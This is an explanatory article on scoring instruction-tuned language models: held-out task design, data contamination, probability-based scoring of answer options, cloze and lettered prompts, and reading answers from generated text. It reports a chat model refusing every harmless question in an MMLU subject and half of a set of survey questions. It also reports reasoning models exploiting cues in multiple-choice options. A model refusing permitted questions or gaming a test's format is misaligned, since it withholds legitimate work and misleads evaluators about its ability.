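# Scoring instruction-tuned language models on held-out tasks: metrics, answer formats and changes in ranking

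## What a held-out task is and how an output becomes a score

An instruction-tuned language model has had a second round of training, on tasks phrased as instructions in ordinary language, such as "Translate this sentence into French" or "Is this film review positive or negative?" Developers hope that the model will also follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. Researchers check this with held-out tasks, which are tasks, or whole types of task, that they keep out of the second round and use only for testing.

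The test also needs a rule for turning the model's output into a score. Several rules are in common use, and each leads to different errors, so two models can swap ranks when an evaluator changes the rule.

### Tokens, prompts and instruction tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first round of training, adjusts the model on a very large body of text until those predictions are good. To generate text, a program picks the next token, appends it and runs the model again.

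The same predictions give the probability of any continuation an evaluator cares to supply. If *x* is the text so far and *y* is a continuation of *n* tokens, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

An evaluator can score either the text a model generates or the probability the model gives to text somebody else wrote. If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second token 0.8 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.4. Such products shrink fast as answers get longer, so evaluators usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead and call the sum the log-likelihood.

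The prompt is the text given to the model. In zero-shot testing, it contains only the instruction and the test item. In few-shot testing, it also contains a few solved examples. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed in both cases.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) called the second round of training "instruction tuning". They used a Google model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Each template was a fixed wording with slots for the parts of an item. They called the trained model FLAN. When they trained on only the inputs and outputs, without instructions, the average score over four held-out types of task fell from 55.2 to 37.3.

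Even the term "zero-shot" was used loosely. FLAN was compared mainly with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Wei and colleagues learned by email that GPT-3's zero-shot scores on two reading datasets came from prompts that included solved questions, though only about the same passage as the test question.

### Three ways to hold out a task

Keeping only the test dataset out of training is a weak rule for holding out a task, because different datasets often pose the same task. In entailment, also called natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A model trained on one entailment dataset has already practised the task that the others test.

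Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the instruction training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. Testing on *c* clusters this way takes *c* separately trained models, so "FLAN" in the results tables refers to a set of models. They also excluded some related clusters from training. When they tested on entailment, they left out the paraphrase cluster as well, and vice versa.

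Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), a large open collaboration, wanted to test one model on several new kinds of task. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, and held out four task types: entailment, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation. They kept paraphrase datasets in the training mixture, whereas the FLAN team had removed them. They argued that entailment runs in one direction while a paraphrase must hold in both, and that earlier work had found that paraphrase training hurt performance on one entailment dataset. However, they held out sentence completion partly because it might be too close to entailment.

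Both teams admitted that such lines are partly a matter of judgement. Sanh and colleagues noted that a question-answering dataset can contain questions that are in effect coreference questions, and that checking every dataset for them would be impractical.

Whether a dataset is held out can greatly affect a model's score. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, T0 scored a median of 33.65% without having trained on it. A related model whose training mixture included HellaSwag scored 85.79%.

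The third design uses many more tasks and divides them into finer categories. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,616 tasks in 76 categories, each task with a written definition and examples. Twelve categories were set aside for testing, which gave 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. For the English track, Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained on 757 other tasks, after removing any that drew on the same source dataset as a test task. Their default prompt contains the task definition and two solved examples, so the test is not zero-shot, even though the task is new to the model.

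### Whether the task was really held out

All three designs control the instruction training, but none controls pretraining, where test items can turn up in web text. The first two teams could check for this overlap. Wei and colleagues removed every test item that shared a run of roughly thirteen words with the pretraining text, scored FLAN on the remainder, and found no general drop. In one reading dataset nearly every item overlapped, but the question and answer appeared together for only 5 of 11,153 items. Sanh and colleagues searched T0's pretraining text in a similar way and found 5.2% of the hypotheses from RTE, a standard entailment dataset.

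Such a search needs the training data. Wang and colleagues compared their model with OpenAI's InstructGPT but could not tell whether InstructGPT's training overlapped with their test tasks, because OpenAI had not released the data. This has become normal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque areas. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page describes opacity about data in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

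Outsiders can try to infer exposure from a model's behaviour, such as assigning suspiciously high probabilities to test items. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which these signals were often weak for modern models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports clearer evidence from a test in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. Every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks.

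A standard filter can leave most reworded test problems in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in other words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces competition set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

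They then measured the effect on MuSR, a set of story-like reasoning problems. They mixed reworded copies of half its items into 10,000 training examples and tested on the other half. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher there than the same models after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean run getting worse, but the other two models showed the gap as well. Scores on the second half rose even though the models had not trained on those items, because the training data contained closely related ones.

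A broader problem can arise without any leaked items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that some developers now include instruction data in pretraining. The researchers compared 56 models, all described as only pretrained, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers trained every model on the same set of similar questions, the lead shrank to half a point on each test.

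The newer models probably led because they had already practised the task. This explanation rests on causal assumptions, which the authors set out. If those assumptions hold, an evaluator can start from a "pretrained" model, follow FLAN's strict rule exactly, and still test on a type of task that the model learned earlier.

We can check whether a task was held out of the instruction training for FLAN, T0 and the model that Wang and colleagues trained, but we have to assume it for a model whose training data is undisclosed. Private test sets are one response to this problem, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as common practice. They keep the test items secret, but a developer can still train on the same kind of task.

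### One item, five steps

Whether or not a task is held out, each test item goes through the same five steps: prompt, output, extraction, comparison with the reference, and averaging. The evaluator makes a choice at each step. For example, in an invented entailment item, the premise is "The ferry to the island did not sail on Tuesday" and the hypothesis is "Nobody reached the island on Tuesday." People could have flown, so the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and the dataset stores the label "neutral".

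The evaluator first writes the prompt, choosing the wording, whether to show the options, and whether to add solved examples. One of T0's templates reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and it turns the three labels into "yes", "maybe" and "no". These choices can change the score. Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten different prompts. The wording that GPT-3's developers had published gave 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of about 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

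The evaluator can either read off the probabilities of the three options or have the model generate an answer. Generating an answer requires a decoding rule, such as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Wei and colleagues decoded greedily, while GPT-3's developers had used beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10, "maybe" 0.30, "no" 0.20 and "Not" 0.35. Greedy decoding then starts with "Not", and the model writes, "Not necessarily. Someone may have flown."

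Extraction turns the model's output into an answer. If the output is a set of probabilities, the evaluator can choose the listed option with the highest probability, which is called rank classification and here gives "maybe". If the output is text, a program called a parser extracts the final answer. A parser that searches for "yes", "maybe" or "no" as whole words finds nothing here, while a sloppier one that looks at the first two letters finds "no". It can also be unclear where an answer ends, and for two reading datasets Wei and colleagues had to mark the answer with curly brackets.

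The fourth step compares the extracted answer with the reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct, here "maybe". Rank classification scores 1 point, and the sloppy parser's "no" scores 0. The stricter parser extracted no answer, so the evaluator must decide whether to count that as an error or exclude it from the total. If the whole reply is scored without parsing, exact string comparison gives 0, and so does a word-overlap score, because the reply never uses the word "maybe". A person would probably mark the reply correct, and another language model acting as grader might too.

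Researchers also choose what counts as a reference answer. Wang and colleagues store a list of acceptable outputs for each item. If such a list included "not necessarily", a lenient enough comparison would mark the reply correct. On one coreference dataset, Sanh and colleagues gave credit whenever the right noun appeared anywhere in the output.

Finally, the evaluator averages the scores over items, then often over prompts, and perhaps over datasets. On CB, an entailment dataset with only 56 validation items, FLAN scored 64.1% averaged over templates and 83.9% with the template that did best on development data.

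A score's evaluation configuration is the full set of choices used to produce it. In the ferry example, the same model received a credit of 1 or 0 on the same item, depending on the configuration.

### Listed options or free answers

Early work obtained answers from the model in different ways depending on the task. For classification, the FLAN and T0 teams gave the model a list of options and took the one it ranked most probable as its answer. Wei and colleagues called this method logically sound but imperfect, because a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes". They added the list of options to the prompt to reduce the problem. For tasks such as translation, which have no list of options, FLAN generated free text.

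Wang and colleagues let the model write freely on every task, including classification, "with no task-specific assumptions", and scored the text by its word overlap with the reference. They called this a more realistic measure of generalisation to unseen tasks. It does resemble ordinary use, where a person types an instruction and the model replies without a short list of options that is sure to contain the right answer. But free writing also tests whether the model guesses the expected form of answer, as the ferry reply shows. The two solved examples in their default prompt reduce this problem but don't remove it.

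In its own team's tests, where it ranked answer options, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, where it had to write its answers, it scored 32.3, well below GPT-3's 45.0 and barely above the 30.2 of the untuned model it came from. They suspected that their style of instruction was too unlike the prompts in T0's training. Because the two comparisons used different tasks, prompts and metrics, they don't show how much of T0's weaker result against GPT-3 was due to the scoring.

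## Choosing among fixed answers by probability

Rank classification scores a model without having it generate text. The evaluator appends each listed option to the prompt in turn and counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. This method needs no parser, and it always yields one of the listed options, even when the model would have written something else.

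Evaluators compute "the most probable option" in several ways, though, and the results often differ.

### Raw sums and the length of an option

Let *x* be the prompt and let option *i* consist of the tokens $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n_i}$. In its plainest form, rank classification picks the option with the largest summed log-probability:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1}).$$

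A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the sum of an option's token log-probabilities. This puts long options at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the average log-probability per token.

Suppose option A is one token long with a log-probability of -2.0, and option B is four tokens long with a total log-probability of -4.0. A scores higher on the total, but B scores higher on the average per token, at -1.0 against -2.0. With natural logarithms, A has a probability of about 0.14 and B only 0.02, but the geometric mean probability of B's tokens is about 0.37, so B is easier to predict token by token.

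Some evaluators divide each option's log-probability by its number of characters instead of its number of tokens. Models with different vocabularies can split the same option into different numbers of tokens, but its length in characters is the same for all of them. However, dividing by characters can favor a longer answer even when the model gives it a lower probability. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.50, "no" wins without the division. Counting the space before each word, "yes" has four characters and "no" has three, so their log-probabilities per character are -0.20 and -0.23, and "yes" wins.

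The T0 team scored each option by the raw sum of its token log-probabilities. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* gives simplicity as the reason for leaving out length normalisation. The omission hardly matters when the options are "yes" and "no", but it may matter a lot on HellaSwag, where the options are whole sentence endings. The team compared T0 with published GPT-3 scores, and GPT-3's developers normally averaged over tokens, so the two models' HellaSwag scores probably came from different formulas.

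### Subtracting what the model would have given anyway

Some phrases are improbable in any context. The running example in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a model may give it less probability than "Puddle" only because the phrase is rare.

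Their correction is to measure how much the question raises an option's probability. The evaluator scores each option twice, once after the full prompt *x* and once after a short neutral prompt $x_0$, and subtracts:

$$s_i = \log P(y_i \mid x) - \log P(y_i \mid x_0).$$

One method scores each option by its log-probability after the full prompt minus its log-probability after a neutral prompt. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". An option that is unlikely after both prompts is penalized little for being rare, since both log-probabilities are low. The difference is a form of pointwise mutual information, and papers often call the method PMI.

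Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice items, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and no instruction tuning. The neutral-prompt correction won or tied most often at every size. For the largest GPT-3 it did so on 62.5% of the sets. But the same model could gain or lose more than 20 points on a dataset depending on the rule, and the best rule varied. These are its accuracies, in percent, on four of the datasets:

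| Dataset | Raw sum | Per token | Neutral prompt subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The exceptions have plausible explanations. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many are strange regardless of context. Correcting for each option's probability without the context removes that clue. In ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases that are likely even without the question, so the raw sum benefits from the bias that the correction removes.

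Holtzman and colleagues also suggested why dividing by length works. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens that are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a phrase roughly tracks how improbable the phrase is out of context. On this account, dividing by length is a crude version of the neutral-prompt correction.

The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. On SST-2, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, the largest GPT-3 beat a 6.7-billion-parameter version by 63.6% to 54.5% under the raw sum, but trailed it by 71.4% to 80.0% when the neutral prompt's score was subtracted. Those results came from a single prompt. Averaged over fifteen prompts, the larger model led under both rules, and scores varied so much between prompts (standard deviations of 11 to 16 points) that the single-prompt reversal is weak evidence about the models.

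### One meaning, several wordings

Besides the length and rarity of the options, answers that aren't on the list also cause a problem. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, so a listed option loses probability to unlisted strings with the same meaning. Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition.

Suppose the options are "yes" and "no", and a model assigns probabilities of 0.25 to "yes", 0.20 to "yeah", 0.15 to "correct" and 0.40 to "no". Rank classification compares only the two listed options and returns "no", although affirmative answers have a total probability of 0.60. Length normalisation doesn't change this result if each word is one token, because every score is divided by one.

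The neutral-prompt correction might fix this problem. If the bare prompt "Answer:" gives "yes" 0.10 and "no" 0.20, the question has multiplied "yes" by 2.5 and "no" by only 2, so "yes" wins. With some other neutral probabilities, it would lose. The correction adjusts for how common each listed word is, but it doesn't add up the probabilities of synonyms. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, that the correction penalises an option that is a good answer to many questions, because such an option is already probable under the neutral prompt.

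To test whether surface form competition causes low raw scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same string both times, so different wordings can't compete. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about -16 to -20 in the original direction but left it at about -12 in the reversed one.

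They concluded that competition was the main cause of the weaker raw scores, but their accuracies support this less clearly than the example does. Across eight model sizes, reversing the items raised raw-sum accuracy in four cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the neutral-prompt correction on the original items reached 89.2%. As the researchers suggested, less natural phrasing in the reversed items may explain some of this, but if so, the test doesn't isolate the cause very well.

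Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to bound the problem without listing every synonym. Add up the probability of all the listed options. Whatever is left over went to strings that aren't on the list. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it can't change the winner, even if all of it belongs to the runner-up:

$$1 - \sum_i P(y_i \mid x) < P(y_{\text{first}} \mid x) - P(y_{\text{second}} \mid x).$$

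In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so competition could not change the prediction. In the yes/no example, the listed options total 0.65. The remaining 0.35 is larger than the 0.15 gap, and competition does change the answer.

### Showing the model the options

A more direct remedy is to list the options in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN's classification tasks, after the word OPTIONS. The list shows the model that "yes" is an accepted answer and "yeah" is not. If that moves the probabilities to 0.57 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", only 0.03 is left over, far too little to close the gap of 0.17, and rank classification returns the answer the model already favoured.

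Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this remedy on six models and three datasets and found that it concentrates the probability. On MMLU, when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, the models put almost no probability on the listed answers. Showing them the options but not the question raised the share to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the share by only about 3 more points, but raised accuracy by about 12. The model learns the expected form of the answer from the list, and the question helps it pick the right one. When instruction-tuned models were given a list of options and two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions.

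Accuracy didn't always rise with the share of probability on the listed options. Across settings on MMLU, it tended to fall as that share rose for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had only been pretrained (a rank correlation of -0.84 for each). For Google's later instruction-tuned model FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the correlation was positive and almost perfect. The neutral-prompt correction generally lowered the accuracy of these two stronger models.

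Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended leaving the options out and normalising the probabilities for models with pretraining only, but listing the options with labels and not normalising for instruction-tuned models. They had no directly comparable pair of models with and without instruction tuning, so the difference may partly reflect the models' overall strength. FLAN-T5's instruction training had also included two of the three datasets, so only MMLU was anything like a held-out test for it.

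It is therefore hard to compare an instruction-tuned model fairly with its own pretrained version. A single prompt format will probably favour one of them, and if each model gets its own format, the score difference no longer comes from training alone.

### Cloze prompts and lettered prompts

Most later work uses one of two formats. A cloze prompt shows the question without the options, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option as a continuation. A lettered prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. FLAN combines the two by listing the options in the prompt but scoring their text.

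*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, illustrates the difference between cloze and lettered prompts with a school question about what Earth's core is mainly made of. With a cloze prompt, the evaluator measures the probability the model gives to each of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" after "Answer:". A lettered prompt lists all four materials, and the model has to give "B" (iron) the highest probability.

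Using letters as answer labels avoids almost all of the problems described above. Each letter is a single token with few synonyms, and how common it is doesn't depend on the content of the answer. However, most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so OLMES puts a space before each label in the list to make it match the answer. The letter with the highest probability as the first token can also differ from the answer the model would go on to write.

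Normalisation can't fix every problem with cloze prompts. If the prompt leaves out the options, "none of the above" has nothing to refer to. Similarly, the question about the Earth's core includes the phrase "which of the following materials", but the prompt lists no materials.

The lettered format also requires the model to connect each letter with the option beside it. Gu and colleagues ran 15 pretrained models on ten datasets with both lettered and cloze prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the eight weakest models did little better than guessing when given lettered prompts but beat chance with cloze prompts. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with lettered prompts and 69.0% with cloze prompts.

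During the training of OLMo-7B-0424, accuracy on MMLU with lettered answers stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already informative. The lettered score then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who tested only with letters would have seen no progress early in training.

Scores published under the same benchmark name often came from different formats. On ARC-Challenge, a public leaderboard that used 25 solved examples and cloze prompts gave Llama2-13B 59.4% and Llama3-8B 60.2%. Meta also used 25 examples, but with answer letters, and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Comparing one model's leaderboard score with the other's score from Meta would therefore be meaningless.

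The rule in OLMES is to run every model in both formats and keep the higher score. For cloze prompts it also fixes the normalisation for each dataset:

- OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge use the neutral-prompt correction, because their answers often contain unusual phrases.
- HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC-Easy, PIQA and Social IQA use the average per character.
- BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" and "no", uses the raw sum, and so does WinoGrande, where the text being scored is the same for every option and only the prompt changes.

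On every dataset, the prescribed rule scored on average at most 1.1 points below the best rule for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the next generation of these models, follows the same standard for its pretrained models, including the rule of keeping the higher-scoring format.

Keeping each model's better score mixes results from different prompt formats in one table, though it seems the fairest option when models differ this much in strength. On ARC-Challenge, StableLM2-1.6B ranks just above Falcon-7B, at 50.6% to 49.7%, but the first figure comes from answering with letters and the second from a cloze prompt. The 0.9-point lead could mean that the smaller model knows slightly more science, or that it has learned to use letters and Falcon-7B hasn't. OLMES also covers only pretrained models. For instruction-tuned models, the evidence from Wiegreffe and colleagues favours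 listing the options.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

All these methods assume that a model that picks the right option could also have produced the right answer on its own. Users rarely give a model four answers to choose from, so a high score matters mainly if this assumption holds.

Choosing among fixed answers is, in principle, easier than checking whether an answer is correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares the two tasks. A model that can perfectly check any answer can solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time, but a model that can only choose perfectly has no way to reject a single wrong answer, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right. Choosing also leaves room for the model to use clues that have nothing to do with the question.

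To see how many such clues exist, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each dataset's training set, or on a random half of the test items if there was none, and tested it on items it hadn't seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version where guessing gives 10%.

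Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If the classifier guesses at random wherever it finds no clue, its scores imply that about 19% of the MMLU items and 34% of the MMLU-Pro items contain usable clues. The right option may be easier to spot in MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be the harder test, because its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options. In one biology item, the correct option is much longer than the other nine. In a chemistry item, nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is just "0".

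Attempts to clean benchmarks have had mixed results. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag from which other researchers removed flawed items, identified partly by checking which ones models could answer without the question. The trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

### Whether models use the clues when they can see the question

Chandak and colleagues acknowledged that these figures describe the datasets and don't show that a model uses the clues in an ordinary test, where it also sees the question. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so a model has to learn many of the clues from that dataset.

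The chemistry item shows how a model can fail to use an easy clue in the prompt. The item asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly at constant temperature, which is zero once the surroundings are included. Gemma3-27B, given the question and the options, calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K, and wrongly chose 3.2 J/K as the closest option.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models answer from the options alone. They built 820 questions, arranged in pairs, from six commonsense datasets. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A model that ignores the question must give the same answer to both, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

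They then ranked twelve models on the original datasets and on the paired questions. Any model that owed its rank to clues in the options should have dropped in the second ranking. The two rankings were nearly the same, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, -1 for opposite ones) at 0.88 with five solved examples and 0.91 with ten, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that clues didn't decide the order of those models. It is weaker evidence about their absolute scores, since the order would also hold if all twelve relied on clues to a similar extent.

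A model can also do well without the question by reasoning soundly from the answer choices. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve newer models on items from three datasets with the question hidden. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read 180 of the models' reasoning traces. Some showed a model relying on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed a question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

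A written trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treated the traces as soft evidence. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the items in training. But if the traces are even roughly accurate, success at choosing the right answer without seeing the question partly measures the knowledge the test is meant to assess, but it doesn't measure the ability to answer without a list of options.

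Comparisons between models may be becoming less reliable. The twelve models from 2024 ranked in much the same order with and without usable clues, but current models seem to differ greatly in how much they can infer from the answer options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 38.3% correctly from the options alone, against 25% by chance. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku got right in at least five of eight option orders. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% without seeing the questions.

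When models are tested without the questions, one that habitually chooses the same letter can beat chance if that letter is correct more often than the others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% this way by answering A on 92% of the items. Ovcharov corrected for this by placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model choosing by position alone averages exactly 25%. Of eighteen models that were not used in the filtering, four still scored between 8 and 27 points above chance, and the others were within about 3 points of it.

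Multiple choice could exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models if strong models gain more from clues in the options. However, Ovcharov's result doesn't show that strong models use these clues when they also see the question. The form of the options matters too, as the same probe found no clues in LEXam, another set of law questions, where the options are pointers such as "i and iii" that mean nothing without the question.

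Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the gain with the question visible, which is the more relevant test. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks with and without options, and graded the free answers by rule, without another model. Their measure starts from a model that can produce the right answer to a share $A_{FT}$ of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest. It compares that model's expected score with the actual multiple-choice score $A_{MC}$:

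$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right).$$

A model that correctly answers 70% of questions without seeing options should score 77.5% with four options if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it scores 85%, *E* is 7.5 points, the gain from the options beyond blind guessing.

When a model reasoned through the question before seeing the options, its multiple-choice score was a good guide to its free answers. Large models that could reason with the options in front of them tended to do significantly better than their free answers would predict. Replacing one option with a version of "none of the above", which was sometimes the correct choice, reduced this advantage, but making the wrong options harder didn't reliably do so. Raman and colleagues noted that it is hard to confine a reasoning model's reasoning to the stage before it sees the options, because it starts reasoning again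 once they appear.

A cloze prompt keeps the options hidden, but it fares worse than multiple choice at measuring whether a model can solve a problem. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and compared each scoring method with a program that checks whether a free answer is mathematically correct. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, and most of its errors came from giving the model credit for problems it couldn't solve when answering freely. Cloze scoring reached only 0.07. A likely reason is that the model has no chance to work through the problem before the evaluator measures the probabilities of the options. To allow that, the evaluator has to let the model write and then find the answer in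 the text.

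## Reading an answer from generated text

To score a written reply to a multiple-choice item, the evaluator looks for the letter of the option the model chose. For an item without options, the evaluator looks for a short answer, such as a name or a number, and needs a rule for deciding whether it matches the stored answer. Mistakes with either kind of item can change a score by 20 points or more.

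### Why the first token can differ from the written choice

With lettered prompts, many evaluators use first-token scoring instead of reading the answer from generated text. This method takes the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply, even if some other token is far more probable. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as its first token, "A" 0.03 and "C" 0.02. First-token scoring returns A, but the model's full reply may be "Sure! The answer is C."

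Instruction tuning makes this more likely, because it teaches models to reply conversationally. A letter can mislead even when it is the most probable first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. If the model refuses to answer, first-token scoring still returns a choice, even though the text contains none.

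In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's written choice differs from its first-token choice. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, asking for a single letter on each MMLU question. They read the written replies with a language model trained on hand-labelled examples. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two choices differed on 51.4% of items, and the model scored 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first token. For Mixtral 8x7b, the strongest of the six, the choices differed on 9.0% of items, and the model scored 66.3% by its text and 65.9% by its first token.

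Two ways of reading a model's answers may give similar accuracy but disagree on many individual questions. A disagreement affects accuracy only if one of the two letters is correct, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. This is how Llama2-7b-Chat's answers could differ on half the items while its score differed by only 6 points.

Refusals can instead make a model score lower on its text than on its first token. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely when scored on its text but did much better under first-token scoring. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about public issues, it refused about half the time, and its mismatch rate reached 66.2%.

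Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch between first-token choices and written answers on OpinionQA for most of them. But when Wang, Ma and colleagues added a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat's share of C answers under first-token scoring rose from about 32% to about 85%. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

A follow-up by an overlapping team shows what this can do to a ranking. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, scored four models on MMLU both ways:

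| Model | First token (%) | Written text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2 | 50.8 |

Gemma ranks last when its answers are read from the first token, but second when they are read from the full text. It usually began its replies by repeating the word "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Llama 2 models began with a space, so the letter was the second. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried reading the letter from these later positions. This made the models' choices slightly more stable when they reworded the questions or shuffled the options, but choices read from the full text were still more stable.

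Reading answers from generated text also introduces some noise. Llama2-7b-Chat has the same first-token score in both papers, but its text score is 41.0% in one and 43.1% in the other.

### Newer models

The mismatch outlived the models of early 2024, though its size varies a lot between models. Cappelletti and colleagues checked how often the most probable first token was an option letter at all. They then tried a remedy called prefilling: the evaluator writes the start of the reply, such as "my answer is:", and reads the probabilities of the next token. The model continues as if it had written those words itself. These are some of their results on MMLU, in percent:

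| Model | Letter is top token | Same, with prefilling | First-token score | Same, with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
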